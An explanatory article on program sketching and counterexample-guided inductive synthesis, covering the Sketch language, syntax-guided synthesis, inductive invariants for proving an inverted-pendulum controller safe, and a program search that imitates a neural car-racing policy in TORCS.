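# Program Sketching and Inductive Synthesis for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning

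## What a controller, a specification and a proof of safety are

In program sketching, a person writes the outline of a program, called a sketch, and leaves some parts blank, called holes. A computer then searches for a way to fill the holes so that the finished program meets a precise requirement. This search is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. Researchers have applied the same idea to controllers. A controller, such as an autopilot, is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and decides what the motors do next. Many recent controllers are neural networks, large formulas whose thousands of numbers a computer tunes by trial and error. They often perform well, but it is very hard to prove that one will never do something dangerous. Sketching can avoid this difficulty by finding a short program that does a similar job and can be proved safe.

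### A pendulum and its controller

A pendulum standing upside down on its pivot falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses this as its main example because Segway transporters and drones pose much the same problem. The pendulum's state at any moment consists of two numbers, its angle from upright and its angular velocity. The controller's action is a push of some size and direction, which it chooses anew at fixed intervals and holds constant in between. A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here it is a function that takes the two state numbers and returns one number, the push.

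An environment model is the set of equations or probabilities that describe how the system moves from one state to the next. For the pendulum, it is a differential equation f, which gives the rate of change of the state s under the action a. Zhu and colleagues use Euler's method to approximate the next state as s + f(s, a) × t, where t is the length of the time step. They note that this approximation can be poor when f is highly nonlinear.

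Reinforcement learning has a standard framework for such problems, the Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by five parts:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a function P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s
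- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1

"Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The pendulum fits the survey's definition except that its next state is certain instead of random, and its states and actions vary continuously instead of being finite in number.

The designer expresses the goal through the reward, and might give the pendulum one point for every step on which it stays up. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the computer which action was right. In practice, it estimates the expected total by averaging over many episodes, which are runs of limited length from some starting state, usually in a simulator.

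### Why a high average does not rule out a rare failure

That average can be almost perfect for a policy that sometimes fails. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained a neural network on a system similar to the pendulum, a pole hinged to a moving cart. A run scores one point per step and counts as a success at 500 steps. The network failed from 226 of 100,000 random starting states. Every successful run scored exactly 500, so the average would have been 498.9 even if every failed run had scored zero. Because the successful runs all had the same score, their scores could not help locate the starting states that led to failure. Other controllers could succeed from those states, so the failures were due to the policy.

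Random testing took about 490 runs, on average, to find a failure in this network. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about an 80% chance of seeing no failures.

Rarer failures take far more tests to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They point out that at least 1/ε episodes are needed to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. A policy that fails with probability ε passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which drops below 5% after about 3/ε tests. For a car that may crash at most once in 100 million miles, this means about 300 million miles of driving without a crash.

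Even then, the figure holds only for starting states drawn the way the tester drew them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of policies that look robust because their developers tested them only on the scenario used in training. A test result also does not carry over to a later version of the same policy. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 parking set-ups from a self-parking agent's training log with the finished agent. It failed on 20 that an earlier version had passed. Testers cannot try every set-up, because there are too many to list and a single simulated run can take tens of seconds. Both papers offer search methods that find failures sooner, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

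### Specifications, tests and proofs

Ruling out failures first requires defining exactly what counts as a failure. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. For a function, programmers traditionally write a pre-condition, which every valid input must satisfy, and a post-condition, which every output must satisfy.

Specifications are harder to write correctly than they look. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, uses sorting as an example. Suppose the specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. Given the list 3, 2, 4, 2, 1, a program could satisfy it by returning five fives. If every output element must also appear in the input, the program could return five threes. If every input element must also appear in the output, it could still return 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, which drops one of the twos and adds a four. To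 rule out all such errors, the specification must require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A proof that a program meets its specification will not reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues specify a set of starting states, with the angle within 20° of upright and the angular velocity within 20° per second of zero. They also specify a set of unsafe states, in which the angle is at least 90° from upright or the angular velocity is at least 90° per second in either direction. The pendulum must never enter an unsafe state, whichever starting state it begins in. In symbols, for all s₀ in the starting set and all t ≥ 0, the state s_t lies outside the unsafe set. There are infinitely many starting states and no time limit, so test runs alone cannot prove that the pendulum is safe.

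Testing runs a program on particular inputs, whereas verification proves mathematically that the specification holds for all inputs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false of the model it was given, and complete if it certifies every property that is true. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so a property they fail to certify may still be true. Soundness is also relative to the model, so if the real pendulum is heavier than the equations assume, a correct proof about the equations may not apply to it.

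Solvers do much of this reasoning. A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and determines whether any choice of their values makes it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. A specification is a claim about all inputs, but a solver looks for one solution, so verification uses the solver to search for an input on which the program violates the specification (Le Goues, 2020, *Lecture Notes*). If such an input exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the program satisfies the specification.

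*A Program Synthesis Primer* contains a formula small enough to check by hand. *A Program Synthesis Primer* (2017) takes x to be an eight-digit binary number and considers the equation

x << h = x × 2

where x << h means x with its binary digits moved h places to the left. Does the equation hold for every x when h is 2? Ask for an x that breaks it, and x = 1 is an answer, because moving its digits two places gives 4 and doubling it gives 2. When h is 1, none of the 256 possible values of x breaks the equation, which proves it for that h.

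### One program for all inputs

If h is unknown, the same equation becomes a synthesis problem: find an h for which it holds whatever x is. The primer's author gave this to Z3, a widely used SMT solver, which returned h = 1. Le Goues writes the general problem as

∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x))

There exists a program P such that, for all inputs x, the specification φ holds of x and the output P(x). The order of "there exists" and "for all" matters because, if it were reversed, the statement would mean only that each input has some program that handles it. A program that always prints one fixed answer might be enough for any single input. For the pendulum, a controller has to be a single rule that works from every starting state, so it isn't enough to know that each state has some series of pushes that keeps the pendulum up.

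A solver can answer a "there exists" question directly, and it can answer a "for all" question by searching for a counterexample. Neither approach is enough when the two quantifiers are nested, because each candidate program raises its own "for all" question and there are usually far too many candidates to check one by one. In the shift example there are 256 values of h and 256 of x, or 65,536 combinations, which a computer can check easily. A program with one unknown 32-bit constant and two 32-bit inputs already has 2⁹⁶ combinations, about 8 × 10²⁸. Solvers for formulas with alternating quantifiers exist, but Solar-Lezama reports that they tend to be inefficient on synthesis problems. One can also try to remove the "for all" variables by algebra, but this can make the formula grow exponentially. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the whole difficulty to an "uncooperative environment",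 meaning that the inputs come from outside and the program has to be correct for every one of them.

A common workaround is to replace "for all x" with a short list of examples. Le Goues gives the resulting question as whether some P satisfies all of φ(x₁, P(x₁)), φ(x₂, P(x₂)), …, φ(xₙ, P(xₙ)). Only a "there exists" remains, so an ordinary solver can handle it. Some examples rule out more candidates than others. In the shift equation, x = 0 rules out nothing, since every h passes. With x = 128, doubling overflows the eight digits and leaves 0, as does shifting by one or more places, so the example excludes only h = 0. With x = 1, only h = 1 passes. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a loop that gets its examples from the failures of earlier candidates.

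### Two meanings of "inductive"

The word "inductive" has two unrelated uses in this field, and both occur in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

In "inductive synthesis", "inductive" means learning from cases. Solar-Lezama describes the goal as a function that matches a given set of input/output examples. The function generalizes from those examples, so it may be wrong on the next input. Deductive synthesis instead derives a program from a full specification, using rules that preserve the specification's meaning, so it produces only correct programs. Its drawback, Le Goues notes, is that a complete specification can be as complicated to write as the program.

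In "inductive invariant" the word comes from mathematical induction, the method of proof in which one shows that a claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it, and concludes that it holds forever. There is no guesswork in the conclusion. An inductive invariant is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- Start: the set contains every starting state.
- Step: from any state in the set, one step under the policy leads to a state that is also in the set.
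- Safety: the set contains no unsafe state.

A system that starts inside such a set never leaves it, and the set contains no unsafe states. The specification covers unlimited time, but a solver can check the step condition because it concerns only a single time step.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only the pendulum's angle matters, that each correction halves it, and that a gust of wind then shifts it by up to 15° either way. The pendulum starts within 20° of upright. This set of starting angles fails the step condition, because 20° can become 10° + 15° = 25°. The set of all angles within 30° passes, because its worst case is 15° + 15° = 30°. It also contains every starting angle and stays well short of 90°, so the pendulum is safe forever, whatever order the gusts come in. The smaller set failed even though the pendulum was safe, which is why a verifier that tries only certain shapes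 of set is incomplete.

Once the state includes velocity again, the set of all safe states will usually fail to be an inductive invariant too. Suppose the angle is 89° and growing at 80° per second, and the time step is a twentieth of a second. Euler's rule adds 4° to the angle, whatever the push, so the pendulum moves to 93°, which is unsafe. An inductive invariant has to exclude states like the one at 89°, which are still safe but will lead to an unsafe state whatever the controller does. One way to describe the invariant's boundary is a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones.

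The step condition is also why researchers are interested in small programs. The next state depends on the action, so the formula that the solver must handle includes the policy. The formula stays short if the policy is a constant times the angle plus another constant times the velocity. A neural network makes it much longer, because every layer and weight must be included. Zhu and colleagues found that the best network verifiers then available were ineffective for proving safety over unlimited time when the system's dynamics were complex.

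## The Sketch system and how it completes partial programs

The CEGIS loop comes from Sketch, a programming language with a built-in synthesizer. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues describe the language in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). They built it for short, intricate routines, such as those inside ciphers, where the programmer usually knows the general method but can easily get a constant wrong. An earlier system, StreamBit, derived programs from a specification using rewrite rules, and only one of its authors could write non-trivial sketches in it. Sketch uses ordinary code instead of rules.

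### The language

The smallest useful sketch is four lines long:

```
harness void main(int x) {
    int y = x * ??;
    assert y == x + x;
}
```

The two question marks are a hole, which the solver must replace with a whole number. The word "harness" marks a procedure whose assertions must hold for every input x. The assertion here requires y to equal x + x, so the hole can only be 2, and Sketch returns the same program with 2 in place of the question marks.

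For larger tasks, the easiest specification is often a slow program that is obviously right, which programmers call a reference implementation. Solar-Lezama (2013), in *Program sketching*, gives the example of finding the lowest 0 in a 32-bit binary number. For a number ending in 01010011, the answer should end in 00000100, with a single 1 to mark the place. The slow program looks at the digits one by one from the right and stops at the first 0. The fast one uses a trick: adding 1 to a number turns the 1s at its right-hand end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. A programmer who remembers only that the trick involves adding constants, a negation and an "and" can write

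~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

and declare that it implements the slow program. Here ~ flips every digit, and & gives a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. In less than a second, Sketch returns ~(x + 0) & (x + 1). In the example, x + 1 ends in 01010100 and ~x ends in 10101100, and the only place where both have a 1 is the third from the right. If the slow program finds the lowest 1 instead, the same sketch becomes ~(x + 0xFFFFFFFF) & (x + 0). The long constant is 32 ones in a row, and adding it has the same effect as subtracting 1.

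Holes can also represent non-numeric choices. Suppose a programmer wants to swap x and y without a third variable, and knows only that the method combines the two with "exclusive or" three times, storing each result in x or y. The sketch makes each step an if-statement with a hole as its condition, which gives eight candidates. Sketch returned a program that stores the results in y, then x, then y. The order x, y, x is also correct, and when a sketch has several correct completions, the solver may return any of them. Sketch has shorter notations for such choices, but Solar-Lezama (2009), in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, explains that they all compile to integer holes. For example, a choice among four expressions becomes a hole with a value from 0 to 3.

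A generator is a blank that the programmer can reuse. It looks like a function, but Sketch copies its body into every place that calls it and fills in the holes of each copy separately. Solar-Lezama's lectures use the generator ?? * i + ?? * j + ??, which covers the linear expressions in i and j. In a single program, one call to it can become 2x + 3 and another 3x + 2y. An ordinary function with holes gets one set of values, which all its callers share. Generators can also call themselves, which lets a sketch describe a grammar of expressions. For example, an expression could be x, a constant, a smaller expression with its bits flipped, or two smaller expressions combined. A limit on the depth of these calls keeps the set of possible expressions finite.

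A sketch can leave open both the constants in a program and the number of times a loop runs. One example is a routine for counting the 1s in a 16-bit number. The textbook method adds neighbouring digits, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four and finally groups of eight, doing all the additions of each stage in a single instruction. Solar-Lezama and colleagues wrote only the repeated step, x = (x & ??) + ((x >> ??) & ??), inside a loop that runs an unknown number of times. Here x >> k moves the digits k places to the right, and each ?? is a hole, a constant for Sketch to fill in. Sketch found a version that runs the loop four times and shifts by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places, which works as well as the textbook order of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The thresholds and multipliers in a rule for steering a car can also be holes.

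### From a sketch to a formula

Let φ be a table that gives a value for every hole, and let σ be an input to the harness. Once both are fixed, the program can run, and either all its assertions hold or one of them fails. Let Q(φ, σ) be the statement that they all hold. In the smallest sketch, φ is a single number c, and Q is the equation x × c = x + x. The synthesis problem is then

∃φ ∀σ Q(φ, σ)

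Sketch searches for hole values that make every assertion hold for all inputs. This is the general synthesis problem narrowed from programs of any shape to a table of hole values with a fixed number of entries.

Each table of values is a candidate, and each input removes the candidates that fail on it, which can be a great many. The sketch for the lowest 0 has two 32-bit holes, a and b, so it has 2⁶⁴ candidates, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. For the input x = 0, the lowest 0 is the last digit, so the correct answer is 1. The sketch gives ~a & b, which equals 1 only if the last digit of a is 0 and the last digit of b is 1. In each of the other 31 places, three of the four combinations of digits still work. That leaves 3³¹ candidates, or about one in 30,000.

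Sketch builds Q by running the program with symbols in place of the unknown numbers. An assignment changes the expression that a variable stands for, and an assertion adds a condition on the symbols. At an if-statement, Sketch follows both branches, each with the hole values that would lead into it, and merges the results. Loops are harder because the number of iterations can depend on the holes. Sketch copies the loop body up to a fixed number of times and rejects hole values that would need more, so it can miss a correct program. The result is a Boolean formula, which a SAT solver can handle.

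Solar-Lezama and colleagues call a program finite if its input has a bounded size and it always stops after a bounded number of steps. A program that multiplies two matrices of known size is finite, but one that searches trees of arbitrary size is not. Their synthesizer is complete for finite programs, meaning that in theory it always finds a completion if the sketch has one.

### The CEGIS loop

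The formula still has a "for all" nested inside a "there exists". CEGIS separates the two:

1. Start a list of inputs with one random input.
2. Find hole values for which Q holds on every input in the list. If there are none, stop, because the sketch has no solution.
3. Keep those hole values fixed and search for an input on which the program fails. If there is none, return the program.
4. Otherwise, add the failing input to the list and go back to step 2.

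Steps 2 and 3 are both plain "there exists" questions. Step 2 solves for the holes with the inputs fixed to known numbers, and step 3 solves for the inputs with the holes fixed.

The smallest sketch, which requires x × ?? = x + x, can be worked through by hand. Suppose the first random input is 0. Both sides are then 0 for any value of the hole, so the solver might return 5. Step 3 looks for an x with 5x ≠ 2x and finds x = 1. Adding 1 to the list of inputs rules out 5 and every other value except 2. No input breaks 2x = x + x, so the loop ends after two candidates. If the first random input had been 3, the loop would have needed only one candidate.

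When the loop stops in step 2, it has proved that no solution exists within the limits set on the holes. If the assertion were x × ?? = x + 1, the input 0 would rule out every value of the hole, because it would require 0 = 1. This result can be frustrating for the programmer. Solar-Lezama reports that people easily forget to include an option the solution needs, such as the null pointer in a linked-list routine. Finding such a mistake can be harder in a partial program than in a complete one.

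The loop must end if there are finitely many candidates and inputs. Each round removes at least the failed candidate, and each counterexample is new because the candidate passed on all the inputs already in the list. The number of counterexamples therefore cannot exceed either the number of candidates or the number of inputs. This is a weak bound, since even simple sketches can have 2³² possible inputs, some have 2¹²⁸, and the number of candidates often exceeds 2³⁰⁰.

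In practice, the CEGIS loop did much better than general-purpose solvers. Solar-Lezama gave four sketching problems to two solvers that accept nested quantifiers directly, the winners of the 2006 and 2008 competitions for such solvers. The 2006 winner solved only the easiest problem, in 94 seconds, while Sketch took 0.1 seconds. The 2008 winner was about as fast as Sketch on the two easier problems but ran out of memory on the two harder ones. Sketch solved the hardest in 257 seconds, or in 11 seconds with a different SAT solver. Both competing solvers are now old. Solar-Lezama did not expect CEGIS to beat such solvers on arbitrary formulas, and its advantage here depends on a property particular to sketches.

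### How many inputs the loop needs

Solar-Lezama's bounded observation hypothesis is that, for a given sketch, there is a small set of inputs such that any hole values that work on all of them work on every input. For example, a routine that removes an element from a doubly linked list can be run on infinitely many lists, but the element is always in the middle, first, last, or the only one in the list. Code that handles all four cases is likely to be right in general. The hypothesis is a generalization from experience, and some sketches violate it.

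The main evidence comes from 30 programming problems, including bit manipulation, integer arithmetic and linked data structures. For most of them, the loop needed far fewer rounds than there were inputs. The number of rounds also varied little from run to run, even though the first input is random and the solver can return any candidate that fits. Only five of the 30 problems had a standard deviation of more than two rounds.

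Solar-Lezama then compared the number of rounds with the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. A straight line fits with an R² of about 0.67, accounting for two thirds of the variation. Its slope is 0.0655 rounds per doubling of the candidates, or one extra round for about every 15 doublings, so a typical round leaves about one candidate in 40,000. The number of distinct programs matters more than the number of holes, because an input that rules out a program rules out every combination of hole values that produces it. One problem had 259 holes of five bits each, but many combinations produced the same program, leaving only about 2⁴⁹ distinct expressions.

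Solar-Lezama's group wrote many of these problems and students in a graduate course wrote others, so they are not a random sample of programming problems. The ones with published solving times, which are largely the same problems, were chosen from those that Sketch could solve in under 15 minutes. A problem that needed thousands of rounds would probably have been excluded. The evidence supports the hypothesis for the kind of sketch that people write when they already know roughly what the solution should look like.

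The largest test was AES, a standard cipher. It encrypts data in 128-bit blocks over several rounds, and fast implementations replace most of the computation in each round with lookups in large tables. To write such an implementation by hand, a programmer has to derive a formula for the table entries, which takes some unfamiliar algebra. The sketch left the tables blank, giving 1,024 unknown 32-bit numbers, and used a direct transcription of the published standard as the reference implementation. Sketch filled in the tables after 655 candidates. It needed many more candidates than for the other problems because each input involves only a few table entries, but it still determined an average of about 50 unknown bits per candidate.

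The solvers spent about 13 minutes generating candidates and 66 minutes checking them. The last ten checks averaged 50 seconds each, compared with about five for the earlier ones, presumably because inputs that reveal an error become rarer as the errors disappear. The finished code encrypted 50,000 blocks in 21.3 milliseconds. The hand-tuned version in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, took 19.7 milliseconds, and the reference implementation took almost 20 seconds.

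The hypothesis is false for one of the 30 problems, in which the sketch adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table with 256 blank entries. Each input, such as 3 + 5, determines only one entry, so the loop took about 240 rounds, nearly one for every possible input.

If a hole has no upper limit, the loop may never end. Solar-Lezama's example takes an input i and asserts that binary digit i of the hole, counting from 0 at the right, is 0 when i is even and 1 when i is odd. The first candidate might be 0, which fails at i = 1. Binary 10 fixes that but fails at i = 3, binary 1010 fixes that but fails at i = 5, and so on. A number that worked for every input would need infinitely many binary digits, so the sketch has no solution. The loop cannot detect this, because some number always satisfies the finite list of inputs collected so far.

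### Guarantees that stop at a bound

Sketch avoids this by limiting the size of the holes, the number of loop iterations and the range of the inputs. For bit manipulation on a 32-bit number, the proof is still complete because the checker covers all 2³² possible values. For integers and data structures, the proof covers only inputs within the chosen range.

Karatsuba multiplication is a good illustration. To multiply two long numbers x and y, split each into a high half and a low half, so that x = x₁b + x₀ and y = y₁b + y₀. The obvious method then needs four multiplications of half the length: x₁y₁, x₁y₀, x₀y₁ and x₀y₀. Karatsuba's needs three, which brings the cost for N-digit numbers down from about N² steps to about N^1.585. The sketch keeps x₁y₁ and x₀y₀ and replaces the other two products with a single product of two unknown linear expressions. A correct completion is

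xy = (b² + b) x₁y₁ − b (x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) + (b + 1) x₀y₀

For 23 × 14 with b = 10, this gives 220 − 30 + 132 = 322, which is right. (*Program sketching* prints a plus sign before the middle term, which would give 382.)

The identity holds for numbers of any length, but Sketch did not prove that. Its solver cannot handle operations of unlimited size, so Solar-Lezama set N to 4 and limited the integers to two bits. For most of the other integer problems, the checker covered only inputs from 0 to 8, partly because the solver's internal notation for integers grows quickly with their range. The programs that passed were also correct for larger inputs, but Solar-Lezama could establish this only by reading them. Similarly, the checker covered list reversal only for very short lists, and a synchronization routine only for three threads going through a loop three times.

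A bound like this would leave a serious gap for the pendulum, which has to stay upright for unlimited time from infinitely many starting states. Zhu and colleagues keep the loop and replace inputs with starting states, but they need a different kind of checker.

### From holes to grammars

By 2013, several groups had built synthesizers that combined a specification with some restriction on the form of the program, each with its own input language. Alur, Bodik and colleagues (2013), in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, defined the problem that they had in common. A problem in their format has three parts:

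- a background theory, such as integer arithmetic with addition, comparison and if-then-else
- a formula that the unknown function f must satisfy for all inputs
- a grammar that generates the expressions allowed as the body of f

The task is to find an expression in the grammar that makes the formula true for all inputs.

The first example requires that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x for all x and y. If the grammar allows only x, y, constants and sums of these, every expression has the form ax + by + c, and none meets both conditions. The first condition requires a = b. If a is not 0, some choice of y makes the value less than x. If a is 0, the value is a constant, and some x exceeds it. A second grammar leaves out addition but allows if-then-else with comparisons. It contains the answer "if x ≥ y then x else y", which returns the larger of the two inputs.

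Three integer holes could replace the first grammar, because a, b and c cover everything in it. No fixed set of holes could replace the second, because an if-then-else can contain another one, to any depth, and each further level would need further holes. Grammars therefore generalize holes, since they can describe programs of unlimited shapes rather than one shape with some numbers missing. Alur and colleagues point out that, in general, no formula of the background theory can express "some expression in this grammar works", even with extra quantifiers. Sketch's recursive generators describe the same sets of expressions, but only down to a chosen depth.

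Translating a sketch into the new format is simple. The finished parts of the program go into the formula, each hole becomes an unknown function, and the grammar lists what may fill it. According to Solar-Lezama's lectures, a grammar is a high-level description that the solver converts into holes automatically, while writing the holes directly in Sketch takes more skill but lets an expert shape the search.

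The CEGIS loop works on grammars too, with a search through expressions in place of step 2. Alur and colleagues list a complete run for the larger of two numbers, with a grammar that also allows addition, subtraction and the constants 0 and 1:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
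| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

Each candidate is right on all the counterexamples above it. The constant 1, for instance, gives the larger number for both of the inputs found by then. The search tried about 200 expressions in order of size. It first tested each one on the known counterexamples, which takes much less computation than calling the SMT solver, and sent only the five that passed to the solver. If two expressions give the same output on every input in the list, the search keeps only one of them as a building block for larger expressions, so it stored only about 80 of the 200.

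Alur and colleagues compared this enumerative search with two others. One found candidates with an SMT solver, much as Sketch uses SAT, and the other made random changes to an expression, favouring those that fixed more of the known counterexamples. Enumeration was faster than random search on all but two problems. The SMT-based search was the slowest and failed to finish 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems. Sketch, whose solver is better tuned to the task, failed to finish only 11. It also synthesized a program to search a sorted list of up to seven elements, while the three prototypes managed four at most.

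The result for enumeration may not carry over to controllers, because none of the grammars for the bit-manipulation problems required the solver to discover an unusual constant. Enumeration is bad at finding such constants, since it may have to try 2³² values one by one, and a controller for the pendulum consists mostly of them. Alur and colleagues also found that the choice of grammar greatly affected solving time, sometimes when two grammars described the same set of functions.

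### Which counterexample to return

The checker in step 3 usually has many counterexamples to choose from. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies whether some are more useful than others, using a general framework called oracle-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes programs and sends queries to an oracle, which is any procedure that can answer them. A query might request an example of correct behaviour, a label for a given example, or a counterexample to a given program. It can also request a second program that fits all the examples so far, together with an input on which the two programs behave differently. This last query is useful when checking a program against its full specification is impractical, as in working out what a piece of disguised malware does. CEGIS is the case in which the learner uses only correct examples and counterexamples.

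Only a sound verifier can establish that a program is correct. The loop also runs with a weaker checker, but the final program then carries a weaker guarantee, which is that the checker found no counterexample. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a language model proposes the programs and random sampling supplies the counterexamples. The paper says that passing this check certifies "nothing universal", only that one sample contained no failure. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) keeps the formal verifier, but its learner proposes a certificate that a control system is safe instead of a program. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) adapts the loop to coding agents that repair existing software.

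Jha and Seshia's main theorems concern infinite sets of candidate programs, where the loop may never settle on an answer. They number the possible behaviours 0, 1, 2 and so on, represent each program by the set of behaviours it allows, and assume that the learner eventually sees every correct behaviour. They compare four checkers by the families of programs each one lets the learner identify. The first checker returns any counterexample. The second always returns the smallest, which seems attractive because small counterexamples are easier to debug with.

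A learner can identify anything with the ordinary checker that it could identify with a checker that returns the smallest counterexample, but it needs more queries. Suppose the ordinary checker returns behaviour number 50. The learner can then submit a program that allows only behaviour 0, then one that allows only behaviour 1, and so on up to 50. The first program the checker rejects gives the smallest counterexample. Jha and Seshia leave open whether small counterexamples make the loop faster.

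The third checker never returns a counterexample above some fixed size, like a bug-finder that examines only short runs. It is strictly weaker. Suppose the correct program allows either every number or just the numbers up to some unknown limit. Correct examples alone cannot settle which, because any finite list of them fits both. An ordinary checker settles it at once: propose "every number" and see whether a counterexample comes back. A checker that stops at 1,000 finds nothing wrong with "every number" when the true limit is 5,000. (The families in Jha and Seshia's own proof can be identified from correct examples alone, so they do not separate the two checkers, but this one does.)

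The fourth checker returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far. This resembles the industrial practice of simulating a system for about as long as its known good runs last. In the example with the unknown limit, it never returns a counterexample, since every number below a correct one is also correct. For a learner that can remember all its examples, this checker is strictly weaker than the ordinary one. For a learner with finite memory, Jha and Seshia find that each checker makes some families identifiable that the other does not. The restriction can help because the learner can test where the counterexamples stop, work out how large its forgotten examples were, and then recover them one at a time.

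The loop always ends in Sketch because the number of candidates is finite, but it may take many rounds. Learning theory gives a lower limit based on the teaching dimension of a set of programs, which is the number of examples a perfectly helpful teacher would need, in the worst case, to single out any one of them. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner which has to identify the program exactly needs at least that many examples in the worst case. For x × ?? the teaching dimension is 1, since any input except 0 determines the constant. For the table that adds 4-bit numbers it is 256, because the teacher has to show every entry to fix its value. Better counterexamples would therefore not have spared that sketch its many rounds, and the loop finished in about 240 only because some of the entries it had not yet seen happened to be right.

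Even when a short list of examples exists, finding the shortest can be very hard. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof uses the set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Here the items are the wrong programs, and each counterexample covers those it rules out.

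## Car-racing programs found by imitating a neural network

Sketch and the grammar-based solvers look for a program that makes a formula true. Fast driving is hard to capture in a formula, because one lap can be better than another without either being right or wrong. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, kept the sketch and replaced the formula with a reward. Given a simulated environment and a sketch S, the problem is to find

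e* = arg max R(e), over all programs e that S allows

where R(e) is the expected total reward when the program e chooses the actions. No single input can refute a candidate, so the search has no verifier to tell it when to stop.

The main test was the practice mode of TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. This mode leaves out pit stops and race strategy, and the neural networks of the time could not handle more than that. The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. Because the latest readings do not reveal the car's full state, the policy takes the history of readings so far as its input.

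### The racing sketch

The researchers expected that a car could drive well by switching between a few standard controllers, but they did not know the right settings or when to switch. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller measures the gap between a sensor reading and its target, called the error. Its output is a weighted sum of the latest error, the total of recent errors and the change in error since the previous reading.

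In plain notation, the sketch is this grammar:

```
P ::= target − latest reading
I ::= sum of (target − reading) over the last five readings
D ::= previous reading − latest reading
C ::= c1 × P + c2 × I + c3 × D
B ::= a0 + a1 × sensor1 + a2 × sensor2 + … > 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives. A complete program is an E, which is either a single PID controller or a condition that chooses between two smaller programs. The holes are the coefficients, each controller's sensor and the conditions. The grammar allows any number of nested conditions, but the experiments allowed at most five.

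The search found this program for acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks:

```
if   0.001 − TrackPos > 0  and  0.001 + TrackPos > 0
then 3.97 × (0.44 − RPM) + 0.01 × sum(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
else 3.97 × (0.40 − RPM) + 0.01 × sum(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's sideways position, with 0 on the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Both conditions in the first line hold only when TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, which means the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The second line then uses a target engine speed of 0.44. Everywhere else, the third line uses a target of 0.40 with the same coefficients. The program does not use the other 27 sensors.

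Suppose the engine speed has been 0.40 for five readings. On the centre line, the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.161, and elsewhere it is 0. If the latest reading is 0.41 instead, the output on the centre line drops to −0.367, because the first two terms add up to 0.121 but the last is 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.488. The large third coefficient damps sudden changes in engine speed. The steering program for the same track is even simpler: a single PID controller that uses only TrackPos and aims for 0.

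### Neurally Directed Program Search

Because enumeration is bad at finding unusual constants, Verma and colleagues enumerate only templates, which are programs with blanks for their numbers, and fit the numbers separately. Their algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search, also uses a neural oracle, a trained network whose actions the program should imitate:

1. Train a neural network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning.
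2. Let the network drive one lap. Record the history of readings at each step, together with the network's action.
3. Enumerate templates from the sketch and fit their numbers so that the programs imitate the recorded actions. Race the closest imitations and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Race the current program for a lap. For each history that comes up, ask the network what it would have done, and add the answer to the record.
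5. Make templates similar to the current program by blanking its constants, deleting some of its parts and regrowing them by the rules of the sketch, with shorter templates first. Fit the numbers and keep the program closest to the network on the whole record.
6. Measure the new program's reward. If it has risen, go back to step 4. Otherwise, return the previous program.

"Closest" means having the smallest total distance

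d(N, e) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over every recorded history h

where N(h) is the network's action and e(h) is the program's. To fit the numbers, the authors use Bayesian optimization, a method that chooses each new set of values to try on the basis of the earlier results.

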